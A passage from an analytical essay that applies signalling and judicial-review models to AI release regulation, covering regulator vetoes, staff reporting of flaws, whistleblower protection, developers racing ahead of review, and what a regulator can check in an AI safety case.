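Suppose the staff want a width of t − 0.3, so b is −0.3. Without a veto, the formula gives 1.1, which is off the scale. The staff can convey nothing because any good news would lead the leaders to go much further than the staff want. The staff would therefore play down good news, and the leaders, who know this, would ignore the report and choose 0.5.

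If we add a regulator that agrees with the staff, and the current width is 0.6, the staff can credibly report whether t is below or above 0.8.

- If they report "below 0.8", the leaders' estimate of t is 0.4 and they propose a width of 0.4. The regulator would like 0.1, but 0.4 is closer to that than the current 0.6, so it agrees.
- If they report "above 0.8", the estimate is 0.9 and the leaders would like to widen the release to 0.9. The regulator wants 0.6, which is what it already has, so it refuses any change.

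Staff whose t is exactly 0.8 want a width of 0.5, which is equally far from 0.4 and 0.6, so nobody gains by misreporting. The veto stops the leaders from responding to good news as they otherwise would, so the staff have no reason to hide it.

The leaders gain as well, even though the veto takes away some of their power. They lose the chance to widen the release when t is high, but they learn when t is lower and can choose a width that better suits that value.

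This works only if the regulator's preferences are close enough to the staff's. In this example, the regulator must want a release more than 0.25 narrower than the leaders do. A regulator that agreed with the leaders would never refuse their proposals, so the staff would have no protection. The result also depends on what happens after a veto. If the only alternative were no release at all, the leaders would have to propose 0.4 instead of 0.5 to win approval, but the staff would still be unable to convey any information. A power to hold a system at its present level of access could therefore draw out information that an all-or-nothing licence would not.

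### Leaders in the middle

Dragu and Board show that when the policy maker's preference lies between the expert's and the court's, review can reduce what the expert tells the policy maker but never increase it. The court may then be better off without the power to review.

Suppose a company's informed staff are product engineers who want a release 0.1 wider than the leaders do, while the regulator wants one 0.1 narrower. Without a veto, the line between the engineers' two reports is at 0.3, and the leaders choose a width of 0.15 after the lower report and 0.65 after the higher one. With a veto and a current width of 0.5, the line falls to 0.2. A report of "below 0.2" leads to a width of 0.1, and after "above 0.2" the regulator keeps the width at 0.5. The veto makes engineers less willing to admit that a system needs a narrow release, because the higher report now leads to a width of 0.5 instead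 of 0.65.

In the following table, each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from the width it wanted, as in the earlier example.

| Who holds the information | Whose loss | Without a veto | With a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious safety staff | Leaders | 0.083 | 0.061 |
| Cautious safety staff | Staff and regulator | 0.173 | 0.115 |
| Keen product engineers | Leaders | 0.031 | 0.051 |
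| Keen product engineers | Engineers | 0.041 | 0.077 |
| Keen product engineers | Regulator | 0.041 | 0.045 |

With the keen engineers, the regulator would do better without the veto, but only if it gave the veto up before they reported. Once it hears "above 0.2", it can get exactly the width it wants by refusing a wider release, so it faces the commitment problem again. Dragu and Board are fairly optimistic about courts, arguing that non-expert courts have incentives to use review in a way that respects concerns about expertise. A regulator that decides each release as it comes may find such restraint harder.

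Most AI companies employ both kinds of people. The same veto might make a safety team more candid and a product team less so, and its overall effect would depend on which team knows more about the danger. The model takes the expert's knowledge as given, so it doesn't cover how hard people look for problems under a regulator's oversight.

### A disagreement about one kind of flaw

Information can go missing between a company's staff and its leaders even when they share almost all of the same values, as they do in this example. Staff test a system and find a serious flaw, a minor flaw or no flaw, each a third of the time. The company can then withhold the system, release it only to vetted customers, or release it broadly.

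| What staff found | No release | Limited release | Broad release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious flaw | 0 | −6 | −20 |
| Minor flaw | 0 | 2 | 4 for leaders, −4 for staff and regulator |
| No flaw | 0 | 2 | 6 |

Without a regulator, the leaders would respond to a report of a minor flaw with a broad release, which staff think is worse than no release. So staff describe minor flaws as serious. The leaders can't tell minor flaws from serious ones, and they release nothing when they hear of a serious flaw. The company never makes a limited release, although everybody would prefer one to no release when the flaw is minor. Everyone's average payoff is 2.

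A regulator that shares the staff's values and reads their report would refuse a broad release of a system with a minor flaw. The leaders would then settle for a limited release, so staff could report minor flaws honestly. The average payoff rises to 2.67 for the leaders, the staff and the regulator alike.

In that version, the company loses some useful releases because its staff exaggerate. The exaggeration can be much more dangerous if serious flaws are rare. If 5% of systems have a serious flaw and 45% a minor one, only one warning of a serious flaw in ten is true. The leaders then do best to ignore the warnings and release broadly, which means they also release the systems whose flaws really are serious. They lose 20 each time this happens, and they would have stopped the release if they could have believed their own staff. A regulator that read the staff's reports would fix this problem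 too, because staff would no longer have a reason to exaggerate.

### If the regulator reads only the leaders' version

Everything so far relies on the regulator seeing what the staff wrote. In practice, a company's leaders approve the safety case before it goes to the regulator, and they may soften it. This changes the signalling game even though the regulator's legal powers are the same.

When the three findings are equally common, letting the leaders write the document lowers the average payoff back to 2. If staff honestly reported a minor flaw, the leaders could tell the regulator there was no flaw and ask for a broad release. Half of the requests for broad release would then come from systems with minor flaws, but the regulator would still approve them because it gains 6 from a system with no flaw and loses 4 from one with a minor flaw. Staff can foresee this, so they go back to calling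 minor flaws serious.

The regulator might not notice a problem, because only systems without flaws reach it and so each approval turns out well. In the version where serious flaws are rare, however, it would approve every system, because the leaders always ask for a broad release and its average payoff, about 0.2, is just above zero. That would include the 5% with serious flaws, and the staff's warnings would stay inside the company.

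The regulator could respond by refusing all broad releases. If the findings are equally common, staff would then report minor flaws safely, but systems with no flaw would also get only a limited release, and the average payoff would be 1.33. This is also an equilibrium if the regulator assumes the worst of anyone who asks for a broad release. Once the regulator cannot see staff reports, it is in the position that Lubensky and Schmidbauer (2018) describe in *Equilibrium informativeness in veto games*. In their model, a biased expert recommends an action, and an uninformed decision maker can only accept it or take an outside option. They note that economists have made limited use of such games because they understood the set of equilibria poorly and disagreed about which one to expect. They give a method for constructing every equilibrium and identify the most informative one.

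Leaders may also control which tests the company runs. *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (Kim, Kim and Van Weelden, 2023) models a proposer who designs an experiment to persuade a veto holder. When the veto holder's loss grows with the square of the distance between the outcome and its ideal, the proposer can do as well as possible either by providing no information or by running an experiment with two possible results.

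The leaders in the company example could commission a two-outcome test that detects serious flaws and passes everything else. The regulator would approve a broad release for every system that passed, since half of those systems have no flaw and its average payoff from doing so is positive. The leaders would get their favourite outcome in every case, worth 3.33 on average. The regulator would get 0.67, far below the 2.67 it gets from reading a full staff report. The test is accurate and the leaders hide nothing about its result, but they have chosen a test that cannot reveal the flaws they and the regulator disagree about.

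A regulator could require the original staff report alongside the safety case, with a record of later changes, but this helps only if staff still write what they think. If leaders control promotions or can move the discussion out of writing, the regulator may receive an unaltered report that already reflects what the leaders wanted. Leaders would find it harder to control private interviews with the staff who ran the tests, although the staff would have to trust the regulator not to expose them.

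### What whistleblowing does before anyone blows a whistle

A second route from staff to the regulator can restore some of the information lost when leaders control what the regulator is told. Let w be the chance that the regulator learns the staff's true finding in time. Leaders who know of a minor flaw can make a limited release, worth 2, or conceal the flaw and ask for a broad one, worth 4 if they succeed and nothing if the regulator finds out. Leaders gain nothing by concealing the flaw if 4(1 − w) is no more than 2, so w must be at least 50%. A penalty for concealment lowers this threshold to 25% if the penalty is 4, and to 10% if it is 16.

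Once w is high enough, leaders stop concealing minor flaws and staff can safely tell them about such flaws. Few people may then ever contact the regulator. The number of reports is therefore a poor measure of a whistleblower channel, because a channel could receive none either because it works perfectly or because everybody is afraid to use it.

Fear of retaliation matters because the staff's threat to go to the regulator has to be believable. In the example, stopping the broad release of a system with a minor flaw is worth 4 to the staff. If they expect to lose more than that through retaliation, they won't go to the regulator, so the leaders can ignore the threat and the staff go back to exaggerating minor flaws. Employees of AI companies can lose a lot through retaliation because they hold much of their wealth in shares. Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had asked departing employees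 to sign lifelong agreements not to criticise the company or risk losing their vested shares. OpenAI dropped the practice after the report and said it had never taken back anyone's shares.

California now protects some of these employees. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, bars developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against staff who assess or manage critical safety risks if they report certain dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. In the EU, the AI Act extends the existing whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act.

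The Californian protection applies when an employee reasonably believes that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the Act. This covers the serious flaw in the example fairly well. It less clearly covers the minor flaw, which caused the original problem because staff had to disguise it as something worse. An employee might still have a case if the company had made a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, which the Act forbids. But the protection would probably not cover ordinary disagreements about whether a release should be limited or broad.

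Wider protection also has a drawback. The staff in the example wanted the same things as the regulator, so they had no reason to mislead it. Staff who are more cautious than the regulator would have a reason to exaggerate when they report to it, just as they exaggerated to their leaders. The regulator would learn more from a whistleblower who brings test logs than from one who brings only an opinion.

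There is little direct evidence of what safety staff tell their leaders, and most of what outsiders know comes from people who were unhappy enough to talk. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, compared with months for earlier ones. The report relied on eight people familiar with the testing, some of whom worried that it had become less thorough. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient. The story shows that there was disagreement and that people took it to a newspaper, but not whether they had already raised it inside the company or had held anything back there.

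### Letting outsiders add to the record

Outsiders, like employees, may know something that a decision maker would rather not hear. American agencies usually make rules through notice and comment, in which the agency publishes a proposed rule, anyone may submit comments, and a court can later examine whether the agency dealt with those comments properly. Gailmard and Patty (2016), in *Participation, process and policy*, model the choices that agencies and interest groups face in this process when both expect judicial review. They argue that even politicised review can have informational value.

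The example of cautious staff suggests one way a court with political leanings could improve the information behind a rule. In that example, the staff had a reason to speak when the reviewer leaned towards them, but not when it shared the leaders' preferences, because then it never constrained the leaders. An interest group could likewise be more willing to reveal what it knows if it expects the court to stop the agency from using the information against it. A group on the opposite side from the court would get no such protection and might say less.

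Comments also reach the reviewer without going through the decision maker. An AI regulator could publish a summary of each safety case and invite comments before it decides. Outside researchers who had found a way round a model's safeguards could then put this on the record, and company leaders couldn't edit their submissions. But outsiders can comment only on what they can see, so the regulator would still depend on the routes above to learn of the staff's unpublished test results.

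### When the reviewer is the one who knows

In an older model, from James Rogers's *Information and Judicial Review* (2001), the court has information that the legislature lacks, because it reviews a law after the law has taken effect, when it is easier to see whether the law suits the circumstances. This could explain why a legislature would create an independent court and leave it alone, even though the court can strike down its laws.

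Park (2016), in *Revisiting a Signaling Game of Legislative–Judiciary Interaction*, found a mistake in the payoffs of Rogers's model and concluded that, without it, the legislature gets no informational benefit from an independent court. In the corrected game, a law suits the circumstances with probability q. With probability r the court shares the legislature's preferences, and otherwise it wants the opposite. Only the court knows these two facts. The legislature decides whether to pass the law, the court decides whether to strike it down, and the legislature can then punish the court and restore the law.

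If the legislature never punishes the court, a friendly court strikes down unsuitable laws and a hostile one strikes down suitable laws. Suppose there are 100 laws, the chance that a law is suitable (q) is 60%, and the chance that the court is friendly (r) is 80%. On average, the court strikes down 32 unsuitable laws and 12 suitable ones. Most of the laws it strikes down are unsuitable, so the legislature prefers to let these decisions stand. In general, this holds when r is at least as large as q, and passing the law is worthwhile when q and r add up to at least 1. In another equilibrium, the legislature would punish any court that struck down a law, so the court upholds everything.

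Park shows that a legislature facing an independent court passes more laws, but a smaller share of them suit the circumstances. Without a court's help, a legislature passes only laws that are more likely than not to be suitable. If all values of q are equally common, 75% of these are suitable on average. With an independent court and r at 80%, the legislature also passes some laws that are probably unsuitable, hoping the court will catch the bad ones, and the average falls to 60%.

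That comparison counts laws as they leave the legislature, before the court has struck any down. After review, 56 of the 100 laws in the example remain, and 48 of them, or 86%, are suitable. If a suitable law is worth 1 and an unsuitable one −1, the legislature gets 40 from these laws with an independent court. It would get 20 if it forced the court to uphold everything. Under Park's payoffs, the legislature does better with an independent court by r − q per law when q is at least one half, and this difference cannot be negative where the legislature leaves the court alone. Park also finds that the legislature still prefers an independent court if r is at least about 71%, averaging over values of q, or if q is at most about 58%, averaging over values of r. The conclusion that the informational benefit has gone therefore seems too strong.

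Park adds a version in which the legislature learns whether the law is suitable before it decides whether to punish the court. A hostile court then stops striking down suitable laws, because the legislature would know and could punish it. In the example, the court strikes down only the 32 unsuitable laws that a friendly court would reject, and the legislature's payoff rises from 40 to 52.

An AI regulator could resemble this informed court after a release if it collected incident reports from many companies and saw harms that no single developer could. Its government would then be in the legislature's position, able to overrule a refusal without fully knowing whether it reflected evidence or just a lower tolerance for risk. With these payoffs, the government would leave the regulator alone as long as it thought most refusals were deserved.

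## How developers adapt to being reviewed

The threat of review can change how a developer works as well as what it reveals. A developer might put its effort where the reviewer will see it, take a risk because the reviewer may step in, or rush a system into wide use before the reviewer decides. Political scientists and economists have modelled similar behaviour in governments and agencies that answer to courts. Their models are theoretical and don't cover AI, so the comparisons with AI companies below are inferences.

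### Work the reviewer can see

Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson (2007), in *Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight*, start from the fact that a court sees only some of the work behind a regulation. It can tell whether an agency followed the required procedures, compiled a detailed record and answered objections. It is much worse at judging the scientific analysis, and some of the work happens in informal settings it can't observe.

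In their model, an agency decides whether to regulate and how much visible and hidden effort to make, both of which improve the regulation. The agency and the court both want better regulations, but the effort is a burden only to the agency. The court uses the visible effort to estimate the hidden effort, and upholds the regulation if it expects the result to be at least as good as the status quo.

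For an AI developer, visible effort might be running standard tests and writing the safety case. Hidden effort might be how hard its staff try to bring out dangerous abilities, or how long they spend on an odd result that outsiders don't know about. Suppose visible effort v and hidden effort h produce a release of quality 8(√v + √h) and cost the developer (v + h)². Without review, the developer does best with one unit of each, for a quality of 16 and a cost of 4. A reviewer that wants more can insist only on visible effort. The developer then cuts back on hidden effort, because each extra unit of total effort costs more than the last.

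| Quality the reviewer requires | Visible effort | Hidden effort | Developer's payoff (quality minus cost) | Payoff if the reviewer could see all effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 or less | 1.00 | 1.00 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 17.3 | 1.86 | 0.64 | 11.1 | 11.8 |
| 18.6 | 2.97 | 0.36 | 7.5 | 11.3 |
| 19.5 | 3.75 | 0.25 | 3.5 | 10.7 |

Review improves quality here because total effort doubles from 2 to 4 between the first row and the last. But hidden effort falls by three-quarters, and the developer could have reached a quality of 19.5 with only about 3 units of effort, split evenly.

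Some useful releases also never happen. Suppose the developer gets 5 if it releases nothing. It would rather release nothing than meet a requirement of 19.5 and get 3.5. An even split of effort would satisfy the reviewer and leave the developer with 10.7, but the developer can't credibly promise it, because once it has done enough visible work to win approval, it would save money by skimping on the rest.

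How much hidden effort falls depends on how visible and hidden work interact. They are independent in the example, but Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson show that review can increase both if visible work makes hidden work much more productive. Detailed test logs might have this effect in AI because they make strange results easier to investigate, whereas a long policy document probably wouldn't. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson also assume that the two sides share basic values, so their model may not apply to a developer that mainly pursues goals the reviewer objects to.

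In this model, the developer has no reason to hide its effort. At a required quality of 18.6, it would gain 3.8 if the reviewer could see everything. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson therefore favour making reviewers more expert, or making disclosure easier, over forcing agencies to disclose. Both remedies have limits. Experts cost money and may pursue their own aims, and adding reviewers is expensive and still leaves gaps. The argument applies to effort, not to bad test results, which a developer may well want to hide.

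How strict the reviewer should be depends on whether the developer's effort also makes the public worse off. If it doesn't, the public gains from a reviewer stricter than the public would be, as long as the developer doesn't give up. In the example, if the public also values no release at 5, the best reviewer requires a quality of just under 19.2, the most the developer will accept before giving up.

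The result is different if the effort uses resources that society needs elsewhere and the public agrees with the reviewer's high standard. At a requirement of 18.6, the public gets 18.6 from no release, 12 from an unreviewed release and 7.5 from a reviewed one. Banning the release would be best for the public, and allowing it without review would be better than reviewing it. AI seems closer to the first case, because a company's spending on safety is a small cost to the public compared with a serious accident. But if the few people who can find dangerous flaws spend months preparing documents, the public also loses some of the other work they could have done.

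The 2025 dispute over OpenAI's shorter testing periods shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge effort they can't see. But the dispute was about speed, so it isn't evidence that paperwork had displaced safety work.

### The ability to carry out a decision well

A good decision can still turn out badly if the organisation carries it out poorly. *Working smart and hard?* (Turner, 2017) models an agency that must choose a policy and implement it. The agency first decides whether to invest heavily in its ability to implement policy, which determines how closely the results will match its aims. It then learns the circumstances and chooses a policy. Finally, a court reviews the investment and upholds or overturns the agency's actions.

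Review sometimes does not affect investment. Turner finds that review can strengthen or weaken the agency's incentive to invest when the court's deference depends on the agency's effort.

A simple example (not Turner's own) shows how both could happen. Suppose an agency has a legal duty to issue a rule, and preparing to implement it well lowers the agency's payoff by 4. The court strikes down any rule the agency has not prepared for, which leaves the agency with a payoff of 0.

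| Value of the rule to the agency if well implemented | Value if badly implemented | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | Doesn't prepare (2 is better than 1) | Prepares (1 is better than 0) |
| 3 | −5 | Prepares (−1 is better than −5) | Doesn't prepare (0 is better than −1) |

In the first row, the agency would have accepted a sloppy rule, and the court prevents that. In the second, the agency feared that its own rule would go wrong. The court removes that fear by striking the rule down, so the agency no longer spends money on implementing it well. This prevents a bad rule, but the public loses the well-implemented one it would have had without review.

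The equivalent for an AI company is its ability to manage a system after release by watching for misuse, repairing safeguards and cutting off particular users. Anthropic lacked one such ability, since it couldn't sort Fable 5's users by citizenship. This doesn't show whether the prospect of review had made the company invest more or less in such abilities.

A company usually has no legal duty to release anything, so the second row of the table applies only if something else commits it to a release, such as a promise to investors or a contract with a large customer. A company in that position might welcome a refusal, because it could blame the regulator for the delay. A regulator could discourage this by checking the company's preparations early enough to order improvements before the planned release. This would require more staff, and the regulator might judge preparations for a system that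 the company later changes.

### Bold action for show

In *Judicial Review as a Response to Political Posturing*, Fox and Stephenson (2011) study elected leaders who take drastic action in a crisis to look competent. A central idea of the paper is that a reviewer can rescue people from their own decisions.

In their model, a leader chooses between a normal policy and an extraordinary one, which is right only in a real emergency. Competent leaders know whether the emergency is real, while incompetent ones know only how likely it is. Voters can't tell which kind of leader they have and are more likely to re-elect one who seems competent.

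In one of their numerical examples, the emergency is real 20% of the time, and half of all leaders are competent. The right policy is worth 0.2 to a leader and re-election is worth 0.8. The chance of re-election equals the probability voters assign to the leader being competent.

If incompetent leaders always chose the normal policy, voters would know that any leader who chose the extraordinary policy was competent. They would think a leader who chose the normal policy had only a 44% chance of being competent. An incompetent leader could then raise the chance of re-election by 56 percentage points by choosing the extraordinary policy, a gain worth 0.44 to the leader. The chance of getting the policy right would fall by 60 points, but that would be a loss of only 0.12. So some incompetent leaders choose the extraordinary policy, which Fox and Stephenson call posturing. As more of them do this,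 the choice becomes weaker evidence of competence, and in equilibrium incompetent leaders choose the extraordinary policy about 12% of the time.

Adding a judge changes the incentive to posture in two ways, if the judge wants the same policies as the voters and follows evidence about the emergency that is right 70% of the time.

- The bailout effect encourages posturing. Because the judge strikes down most of the mistaken proposals, bold action reduces an incompetent leader's chance of ending up with the right policy by only 10 points, instead of 60.
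- The legitimation effect usually discourages it. The judge strikes down 62% of the extraordinary policies that incompetent leaders propose but only 30% of those from competent leaders, so voters think less of a leader whose policy the judge rejects.

In this example the bailout effect is slightly stronger. Posturing rises from 12% to 15%, and the chance of ending up with the right policy falls from 86.4% to 86.3%. The loss is tiny, but one might have expected a well-meaning and moderately well-informed judge to raise that chance.

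A judge whose evidence was right only 50.1% of the time would do less damage, because the judge would defer to the leader and the outcome would be the same as without review. The better-informed judge would also like to promise to defer, because this would reduce posturing. But once a proposal arrives, the judge does better by following the evidence, so the promise isn't credible. Fox and Stephenson suggest that legal doctrines under which courts refuse to hear certain kinds of case may be attempts to make such a promise.

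Review does help in some of their other examples. In one, only 20% of leaders are competent, all leaders care even more about re-election, and the judge's evidence is right 60% of the time. The judge then strikes down every extraordinary policy, and the chance of the right outcome rises from 77% to 80%. As a result, however, voters learn nothing about which leaders are competent.

In an AI company, the leader might be a chief executive who wants to convince investors that the company is ahead of its rivals. An executive who doesn't know whether a new system is safe could apply to release it anyway, counting on the regulator to catch any serious problem. A refusal would discourage this only if it made investors think less of the executive. If investors instead took the refusal as proof that the system was powerful, or blamed an overcautious regulator, the legitimation effect would disappear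 or even reverse, encouraging posturing.

Outsiders would struggle to show that an executive had relied on the regulator in this way, because the application would look like any other. Governments also have few established procedures for reviewing AI releases in advance, so executives have had few chances to do it.

The timing of the decision also matters. Fox and Stephenson note that review after the election produces the bailout effect without the legitimation effect. In the example with a 70% accurate judge, posturing would then rise to about 18%. Similarly, a regulator's refusal would do less to discourage an AI executive if it came after the company had raised money based on the announced release. The refusal might still have some effect on an executive who expected to need investors again.

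Another remedy is to make bold action costly. In an earlier version of their work, Fox and Stephenson showed that a judge able to do this could eliminate posturing. In the example without a judge, an added cost of between about 0.32 and 0.64 would work as a costly signal, deterring every incompetent leader from the extraordinary policy while competent leaders would still choose it in a real emergency. A regulator would find it difficult to set the right cost, because bluffs would continue if it were too low and competent executives would be deterred if it were too high.

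### Going too far to be stopped

A developer can also try to make its decision too disruptive to reverse. *Reversal Costs and Executive Overreach* (Antonioli Mantegazzini and Trombetta, 2026) models a government that puts a legally doubtful policy into effect before a court can rule on it. The government chooses how aggressive to be, meaning how far it stretches the law and how quickly and widely it acts. The court sees everything, so this isn't a signalling game. The court dislikes the policy, but striking it down would disrupt the lives of people who have already adjusted to it.

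In the paper's numerical example, upholding a policy of aggressiveness a costs the court 2a², while striking it down costs a⁴.

| Aggressiveness | Court's loss if it upholds the policy | Court's loss if it strikes the policy down | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.06 | Strikes it down |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | Strikes it down |
| 1.41 | 4 | 4 | Upholds it |
| 2 | 8 | 16 | Upholds it |

A government whose ideal policy is 1 knows that the court would strike that policy down, so it goes further than it wants, to 1.41, where the court prefers to leave the policy alone. Antonioli Mantegazzini and Trombetta call this overreach. A government that wants less than about 0.71 gives up, because 1.41 is too far from its ideal, and one that wants more than 1.41 gets the policy it wants.

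Overreach makes everyone worse off than if the court had upheld the milder policy. If the public shares the court's view, it loses 4 instead of the 2 it would lose without review. The government doesn't get its ideal policy either. The court would have liked to promise to uphold a policy of 1, but once it faced such a policy it would prefer to strike it down.

The result depends on the disruption from striking down a policy growing faster than the harm from the policy itself. If the exponents in the example are swapped, so that the court's loss is 2a⁴ from upholding and a² from striking down, the court upholds policies up to 0.71 and strikes down anything more aggressive, so the government that wanted 1 settles for 0.71. Antonioli Mantegazzini and Trombetta expect overreach in areas such as trade, where businesses make expensive adjustments, but not in surveillance, where the harm from an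 extreme law may grow especially quickly.

Their main illustration is the case on President Trump's tariffs, which the US Supreme Court heard in November 2025. Justice Barrett asked the lawyer challenging the tariffs whether refunding the money would be "a complete mess". Justice Kavanaugh warned about refunds in 2026, but in a dissent, which implies that the majority ruled against the tariffs anyway. So the case shows that judges worry about the cost of reversal, but it doesn't show that this worry leads them to uphold an aggressive policy.

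### Release and internal use before review

An AI developer can create the same kind of disruption by signing up customers quickly. Once thousands of businesses have built products on a model, withdrawing it harms people who did nothing wrong. If the developer publishes the model for anyone to download, nobody can recall the copies.

The regulator's uncertainty makes this worse. Suppose an unsafe system would cause €100 million of harm for every million customers, while withdrawing a system from n million customers would cause disruption worth €n² million. If the regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that the system is unsafe, it will withdraw the system only if fewer than 10 million customers use it. If the regulator thinks the chance is 50%, the limit is 50 million. A developer that expects evidence against its system to build up therefore has a reason to gain customers before that happens.

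If the danger were large enough, though, the regulator would act however many customers the developer had. If the harm also grew with the square of the number of customers, and by more than the disruption did, signing up more customers would not protect the developer. The US government restricted Fable 5 only three days after its release, probably before many customers depended on it, so that case is weak evidence of how a government would treat a system that had been in use for a year.

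Internal use raises a similar problem. If review begins only when a developer wants to release a system, the developer may already be using it to write software, run experiments or build the next system. Refusing the release would not undo any of this, and an order to stop using the system internally would disrupt the company's work. A dangerous system could also cause harm inside the company before the regulator had seen a safety case. Outsiders see little internal use, so it is hard to know whether developers ever time it to get ahead of review.

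A regulator could also require review before internal use. But developers have to run a system to test it, so the rule would have to distinguish testing from ordinary work. A company could call almost any early use a test, and a rule strict enough to prevent that might also delay the experiments that a safety case needs.

### What the remedies cost

Antonioli Mantegazzini and Trombetta recommend limiting what a government can do before the court rules. They propose several ways to do this, but each has a drawback when applied to AI.

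A stay puts the decision on hold until the review is finished. It prevents customers from becoming dependent on the system, but it delays safe systems as well as unsafe ones. If 80% of systems are safe and every review takes three months, 100 reviews delay safe systems by a total of 240 months. French constitutional review used to work in much the same way, because the court examined laws before they took effect.

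Phased implementation lets a developer start with a limited number of users. This gives the public some of the benefit early and keeps the system easy to withdraw. But a small trial can miss rare problems. If a system seriously harms one user in 100,000, a trial with 10,000 users has only about a 10% chance of revealing it.

Faster review gives customers less time to become dependent. It would also help with posturing if the decision arrived while investors were still judging the executive. However, rushing is likely to lower the detection rate, and hiring enough specialists to work both quickly and carefully would be expensive.

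An advisory opinion would let the reviewer commit in advance to accepting a moderate policy. In the example, a government that wanted a policy of 1 would then have no reason to go to 1.41. This works well in a model where the court knows everything. An AI regulator that promised approval early might later learn that the system was dangerous. It would then have to break its promise or allow the release.

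The remaining approach is to make reversal less disruptive. For tariffs, the government could hold the revenue in escrow to make refunds simple. For AI, a regulator could require developers to keep an older model available, or important customers to have a substitute ready. Customers would pay for these precautions even if the regulator never withdrew anything.

Making reversal only slightly easier can backfire. Antonioli Mantegazzini and Trombetta mention that overreach doesn't always grow as reversal gets harder, and their example shows why. Suppose the government's ideal policy is 1.2.

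| Court's loss from striking the policy down | Mildest policy the court upholds | Government's choice | Public's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| a⁴ | 1.41 | 1.41 | 4 |
| Half of a⁴ | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| A quarter of a⁴ | 2.83 | No policy | 0 |

When reversal becomes half as disruptive, the government has to go further to deter the court, and still finds it worthwhile to do so. It gives up only if the disruption is reduced by more than that. Likewise, if a regulator required AI customers to have a partial substitute, the developer might respond by signing up more customers.

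## What a regulator can check in an AI safety case

However a developer adapts to review, the regulator still has to decide whether a particular system is safe enough. For a frontier AI system, it would do so largely by reading a safety case. The regulator could verify some parts of the case in a few days, but nobody, including the developer, can currently verify some of the others. The case's conclusion usually depends on both.

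### The parts of a safety case

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four components. The objectives define what counts as safe enough. The arguments form a hierarchy in which sub-claims together imply one top claim, that the system meets the objectives. The evidence supports the claims at the bottom of the hierarchy. The scope describes the system, who will be able to use it and the assumptions that the rest of the case depends on.

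A safety case's top claim concerns an outcome, so a developer cannot establish it just by showing that it ran the usual tests or kept to its own safety framework. The developer also has to justify the framework, for example by explaining why a system just below a danger threshold is safe enough to release. Energy, petrochemical and transport companies used to follow fixed design rules rather than make safety cases. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules did not make companies examine their own systems' safety thoroughly. Safety cases do, but the regulator then has to judge an argument, which is harder than checking compliance with a rule.

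In their sketch of a safety case for a general-purpose AI model, Buhl and colleagues set the objective that the model has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Nobody could confirm this by watching the system, because even if the risk is constant, showing with 95% confidence that it is this low would take about 30 million years of operation without such an event. The developer therefore has to argue indirectly. The sketch uses an inability argument, which is that the model is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch only as an illustration and don't claim that such a case would be sound.

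### A claim about cyberattacks

Suppose a developer wants to sell access to a model, and the top claim in its safety case is that the model cannot give anyone serious help with a cyberattack. The developer might divide this claim into four sub-claims.

1. Security experts have identified the tasks a model would have to perform to be of serious help.
2. The model failed those tasks in the developer's tests.
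3. Users will not get much more out of the model than the testers did.
4. If the model or the available tools improve, the developer will test again before the earlier results go out of date.

The following table sorts the contents of this case by the kinds of signal described earlier.

| Part of the case | What the developer files | Kind of signal | What the regulator can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | A statement that customers can use the model but not download it | Commitment open to inspection | Check how the developer provides access |
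| Sub-claim 1 | The experts' names and their list of tasks | Hard evidence of the consultation, if the experts confirm it; cheap talk about whether the list is complete | Ask other experts what is missing |
| Sub-claim 2 | Test scripts and full logs | Hard evidence, if the regulator can rerun the tests | Rerun a sample |
| Sub-claim 3 | A statement that the testers tried hard | Cheap talk | Very little |
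| Sub-claim 3 | A report by outside hackers who spent two months on the model | Costly signal | Interview the hackers |
| Assumption | A forecast that a year of new tools will improve the model by no more than a stated margin | Cheap talk when filed | Compare the forecast with later results |
| Sub-claim 4 | A promise to retest once the model has used up that margin | Commitment open to inspection | Audit the retests |
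| Argument | The reasoning that a model which fails these tasks cannot help a real attacker | None of these, since the regulator can judge the reasoning directly | Look for counterexamples |

An item's place in the table depends on what the regulator can do. If it cannot run the model, the test logs are only text that the developer could have made up. Hiring outside hackers costs safe and unsafe developers the same, so the hackers' report separates the two only if an unsafe developer fears that the hackers will find something and that the regulator will hear about it. If the developer can withhold an unfavourable report, an unsafe developer risks little more than the fee.

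The argument is the easiest part to examine because the regulator doesn't need access to the model, but it is also easy to leave out. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises a template for a cyber safety case for this omission. The template includes a claim that the system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack and supports it directly with evidence, without explaining why that evidence would establish the claim. In the example above, a developer would make the same omission by filing the failed tests without the last row of the table.

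Doubts about the parts also add up. If the top claim requires all four sub-claims and the argument linking them to be right, and each is independently 95% likely to be right, the top claim is only 77% likely to be true. To reach the 91% that the regulator needed in the running example, each part would have to be about 98% likely. If sub-claim 3 is only 80% likely, the top claim can be at most 80% likely, however strong the evidence for the other parts.

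### When the developer does not know either

Sub-claim 3 depends on what thousands of users will discover after the release, so the developer cannot know whether it is true. The signalling models assume that the sender knows its type, and that assumption does not hold here. If developers of safe and unsafe systems have the same information, they have no reason to act differently, so they pool, whatever fee the regulator charges for an application and whatever it requires in a document.

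A developer's willingness to prepare an expensive safety case can still reveal its confidence. How much the regulator can learn from that confidence depends on its source. Suppose again that 80 of 100 systems are safe and that only confident developers apply.

| Source of confidence | Applicants | Safe systems among them | Chance that an applicant is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperament: half of all developers are confident, whatever their system is like | 50 | 40 | 80% |
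| Partial knowledge: 90% of developers with safe systems are confident, and 30% of those with unsafe ones | 78 | 72 | 92% |
| Not having looked: half of developers test thoroughly and the rest don't | 70 | 60 | 86% |

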